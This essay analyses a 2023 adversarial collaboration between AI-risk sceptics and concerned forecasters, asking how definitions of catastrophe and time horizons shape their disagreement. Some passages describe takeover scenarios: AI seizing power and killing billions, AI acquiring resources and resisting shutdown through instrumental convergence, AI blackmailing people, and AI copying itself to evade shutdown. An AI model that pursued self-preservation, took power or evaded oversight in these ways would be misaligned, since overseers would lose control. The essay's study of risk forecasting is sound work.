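If people disagree about AI risk mainly because they picture different catastrophes, a single written definition should bring their estimates together. The best test so far is a debate that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) call it an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

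They recruited 11 sceptics from the 2022 tournament, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants who worked on AI safety or knew the subject well. For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and held paired video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

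A group of sceptics and a group of people concerned about AI risk estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Both groups defined this as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse" (a million years with either yearly world output below $1 trillion or fewer than a million people). Over two months of debate, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The final medians still differed by a factor of 167, even though the groups shared a definition. By comparison, Paul Christiano's estimates of the chance of doom range from 11% to 46% depending on what "doom" means, a factor of about four.

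The size of that gap isn't typical of AI experts, because the organisers chose sceptics who had put the probability of extinction below 1% and concerned participants whom they expected to put it above 10%. The study is more useful for seeing how the gap changes when the same people consider a different outcome.

### Widening the outcome

The participants also estimated the probability that more than 60% of humanity would die within five years, and the probability of a broad set of severe harms. This set consists of extinction, a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level, and AI making life so miserable that people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. In 2020–2022, the median country was Bolivia, at 5.7.

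| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 points |
| Over 60% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 | 31 points |
| Any of the broad set of harms by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27 points |
| Any of the broad set within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise how closely the groups agree in the last row. But that row differs from the first in both the outcome and the time window, so the definition of catastrophe can't fully explain the closer agreement. The third row widens the outcome but keeps the 2100 deadline, which cuts the ratio from 167 to 4.6, a factor of 36. Extending the deadline to 1,000 years cuts it by a further factor of 3.5.

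The pattern is different when the gap is measured in percentage points. Widening the outcome increases the gap from 20 points to 27, and only the longer deadline reduces it, to 10. Someone could therefore conclude from the same answers that definitions explain most of the disagreement or none of it, depending on which measure they use.

Both measures are valid. The ratio between the groups' estimates roughly indicates how much evidence it would take to persuade a sceptic, while the difference in percentage points matters more for comparing expected harm. If eight billion people are alive, a 31-point gap in the estimated probability that at least 60% of them die amounts to a difference of about 1.5 billion expected deaths, even though the ratio between the groups' estimates is smaller on this question than on existential catastrophe.

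Part of the fall in the ratio is also arithmetic. A probability can't exceed 100%, so once the sceptics say 30%, nobody can give an answer more than 3.3 times as high. How the organisers chose participants probably contributed too. They picked people for their extreme views on extinction or existential catastrophe, and groups chosen for their answers to one question will usually be closer together on others.

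Even where the totals are similar, the groups expect different outcomes. The table shows their median forecasts for each part of the broad set.

| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% |
| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
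| Life becomes miserable, mainly because people misuse AI | 4% | 2% |
| Life becomes miserable, mainly because of AI itself | 2.5% | 1% |

Extinction makes up less than 1% of the sceptics' total and about two-thirds of the concerned group's. (Medians don't necessarily add up, and the concerned group's parts come to 23.5%, well below their 35% estimate for the whole set.) The sceptics' figure for the broad set is high mostly because they see a 4% chance of something like a global surveillance state, a higher estimate than the concerned group's. A broad definition can therefore hide disagreement about which outcomes are likely, because it combines dystopia and extinction in one number.

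The sceptics and the concerned group roughly agree about the risk over 1,000 years. The sceptics' 30% is 100% minus their median for "none of these harms", 70%. They also gave 7.6% for harm before 2100, 12% for the following century and 20% for 2200 to 3023, which add up to 39.6%. The concerned group's figures for the same periods, 35%, 3% and 1%, add up to 39%, so this method leaves almost no gap. But the concerned group puts nine-tenths of the risk before 2100, while the sceptics put less than a fifth of it there. The two groups therefore disagree a great deal about the risk that matters for decisions about AI in the next few decades.

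### Catastrophes that the definition leaves out

Ryan Greenblatt objected that the study's definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI. He thinks AI systems that took over would probably make the economy grow enormously and keep some people alive. In one of his scenarios, they kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people while seizing power, then give the survivors perhaps a trillionth of all available resources, enough to support a very large population. In another, AI systems win legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning almost everything. Output stays above $1 trillion and the population stays above a million in both scenarios.

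On Greenblatt's view, a person who put existential catastrophe from AI at 40% should have answered about 10%. The participants were probably less affected than that, since the concerned group's estimate less than doubled when they considered the broad set of harms. But the broad set would also leave out a peaceful takeover, because people might live comfortably under it. The study therefore can't show how far apart the groups are on loss of control.

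Participants who were concerned about AI risk gave a median date of 2045 for when AI would take over from humans as the main influence on the future. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never". Some participants didn't think this change would necessarily be bad, and it could include people choosing to follow the advice of AI systems that serve them well.

The organisers replied that they had found no satisfactory way to resolve a question about an "unrecoverable dystopia". A judge would have to decide both that life had become terrible and that it could never recover. Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. This test is better than a million years of low output because a judge could apply it soon after the takeover. But it would also count AI successors that people had chosen and were happy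 with, so Greenblatt added a condition that the people who appointed them would later regret it. This condition again requires some of the judgement the organisers were trying to avoid.

Two participants' revisions show how the definition affected individual answers. One concerned participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that don't immediately cause extinction, and put 10% on such an outcome. This person had not necessarily become more hopeful about keeping control of AI. One sceptic went from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly after noticing that a disaster before 2100 would count if it led to extinction later, then down to 0.2% after working out that output below $1 trillion implied the death of at least 85% of people. The sceptic's final estimate was double the original, partly because of a more careful reading of the same definition, but it was still a hundred times lower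 than the concerned participants' median.

### What the groups still disagreed about

Many sceptics argued that humans would be hard to wipe out, and the question about 60% of humanity helps estimate how much this contributes to the disagreement. If we treat every existential catastrophe as also killing that many people within five years, which is roughly but not exactly true, the sceptics' medians imply that 12% of such disasters would become existential catastrophes, and the concerned group's imply 62.5%. The 167-fold gap is then the product of a 32-fold disagreement about whether AI will kill most people and a 5.2-fold disagreement about what happens to the survivors, so the second accounts for a smaller part of the dispute.

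In one exchange, participants disagreed about what would meet the definition of collapse. A sceptic noted that more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea live by subsistence farming in rural areas, and that they alone would keep the population above a million. A concerned participant pointed out in a call that these people would produce far less than $1 trillion a year, so the outcome might still count as a collapse. Another sceptic answered that they would have to stay that poor for a million years for it to count.

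Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how quickly this would change the world. Sceptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of tasks that still need people, as with self-driving cars. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Concerned participants replied that AI would speed up AI research, and that a system without robots could pay or blackmail people to act for it.

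The gap between the groups was especially large on economic growth. The sceptics gave a median probability of 2%, and the concerned group 43%, that world output would grow explosively in some year by 2070, to more than 115% of its previous record. The highest estimate among the sceptics was 11.2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 15%. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would signal more danger, eight thought it would signal less, and four thought it made no difference. Some of those who expected less danger reasoned that people who could use AI to produce that much growth must have learned to control it.

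The groups also disagreed about what goals AI systems would have. The concerned participants relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. An AI system might then kill people because they were in the way. Sceptics accepted that this was possible but saw no good reason to think it likely. They argued that few possible goals would require getting rid of humans, that violence and deception have serious drawbacks, and that systems trained on human data would learn human values. One sceptic put the chance that a superintelligent system would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some of the others would find this high.

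Sceptics thought society would react to early harm, and compared it to an immune system. Concerned participants thought regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and that competition rewards the least careful companies. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project. Three of those six cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, which was stronger than they had expected.

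The two groups disagreed on these arguments because they differed over how far to trust long chains of theory. If most experts who had thought carefully about it accepted a theoretical solution to controlling advanced AI, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%. Sceptics generally wanted demonstrations. The most useful question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance and the concerned group 25%. Yet learning the answer would be expected to remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair, mostly because the concerned person would become slightly less concerned if the answer were no.

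People may imagine different events even when they are asked the same question. Asked about AI that resists being shut down, someone who expects AI to be harmless may picture a trivial case that barely meets the criteria, while a worried person may picture a system defying governments. They would seem to disagree about how alarming the event is, but might react identically to any particular case. Rosenberg and colleagues list this among their study's limitations. Better questions would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

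### Familiarity with AI safety

Some critics thought the tournament's sceptics didn't know the arguments. Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives this idea some support. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Of all participants, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name.

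People who knew the concepts tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those less familiar. Field describes two opposing views of AI, as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent. This suggests that some disputes over AI risk are about what "AI" means rather than what "catastrophe" means, since a person imagining better software and a person imagining a new species could answer the same question very differently.

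But familiarity with safety concepts probably explains only a small part of the disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with that concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. Much of the correlation may have come from the safety researchers, who both knew the concepts and were worried. Most of them came from a fellowship that Field also attended. Only about a tenth of the people invited replied, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

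Field also ran an experiment that randomly assigned participants to read one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article. Their opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to show that the texts had any effect. A short passage may be too weak a test. The adversarial collaboration was a much stronger one, and its median sceptic moved by 0.02 percentage points after 80 hours of work on the project.

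The survey also has a definition problem, because two of its statements about catastrophic risk don't specify a probability. 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. Those answers are consistent, since a person can think a risk is serious but smaller than the public has heard.

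### Are the probabilities worth having?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more basic criticism in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If a probability has no reliable basis, defining the event more precisely clarifies the question without making the estimate more reliable. They don't think policy should depend on forecasts of rare or unique events that involve human societies. They prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

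Reaching 2100 without an existential catastrophe would be only weak evidence for the sceptics' view. Their median estimate gave that outcome a 99.88% chance, and the concerned group's gave it 80%, so it would favour the sceptics by 1.25 to 1. Someone who had considered the two estimates equally likely to be right should then put about 56% on the sceptics' estimate. A catastrophe would favour the concerned group by 167 to 1, but there might be no survivors to learn from it.

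Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities are useful for policy even for events like these. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and had helped write the report on the adversarial collaboration, argued that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress well. They can be used alongside other tools, such as planning for several scenarios. This is a good argument for forecasting AI progress over the next few years, but a weaker one for forecasting extinction by 2100, unless people who are good at short-range forecasts are also good at long-range ones.

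There is little evidence that people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over many decades. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that most research on forecasting skill covers questions about geopolitics that resolve within two years. In one large project, the average question was open for 214 days, and the period from 2023 to 2100 is about 130 times as long. Philip Tetlock and others have found that, on some kinds of question, experts forecasting 25 years ahead can beat a simple extrapolation of past frequencies, although they are much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead.

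The short-range forecasts that can now be checked suggest that the tournament's participants underestimated AI. The superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts were closer, but one milestone can't establish which group forecasts better. The milestone also concerns AI's capabilities, and the sceptics' low estimates of catastrophe didn't depend on AI staying weak, since they already gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100.

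Faster progress may even push the groups further apart. One question in the adversarial collaboration was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving one of several famous open problems in mathematics, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. In 2023, seven of the eight concerned participants who answered said a yes would make them more worried, while six of the nine sceptics said it wouldn't change their estimate.

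Unreliable estimates are not in themselves a reason to do nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. One reader objected that this is itself a confident judgement about the size of the risk. A government that waits for better evidence is also relying on the danger being small in the meantime.

Some decisions may not need a precise number. One of the sceptics thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". That reasoning works for precautions with few drawbacks, such as testing AI systems for dangerous abilities before release. It doesn't settle whether to halt AI development and give up years of medical and economic progress, which could be worthwhile at a 25% risk but a mistake at 0.1%.
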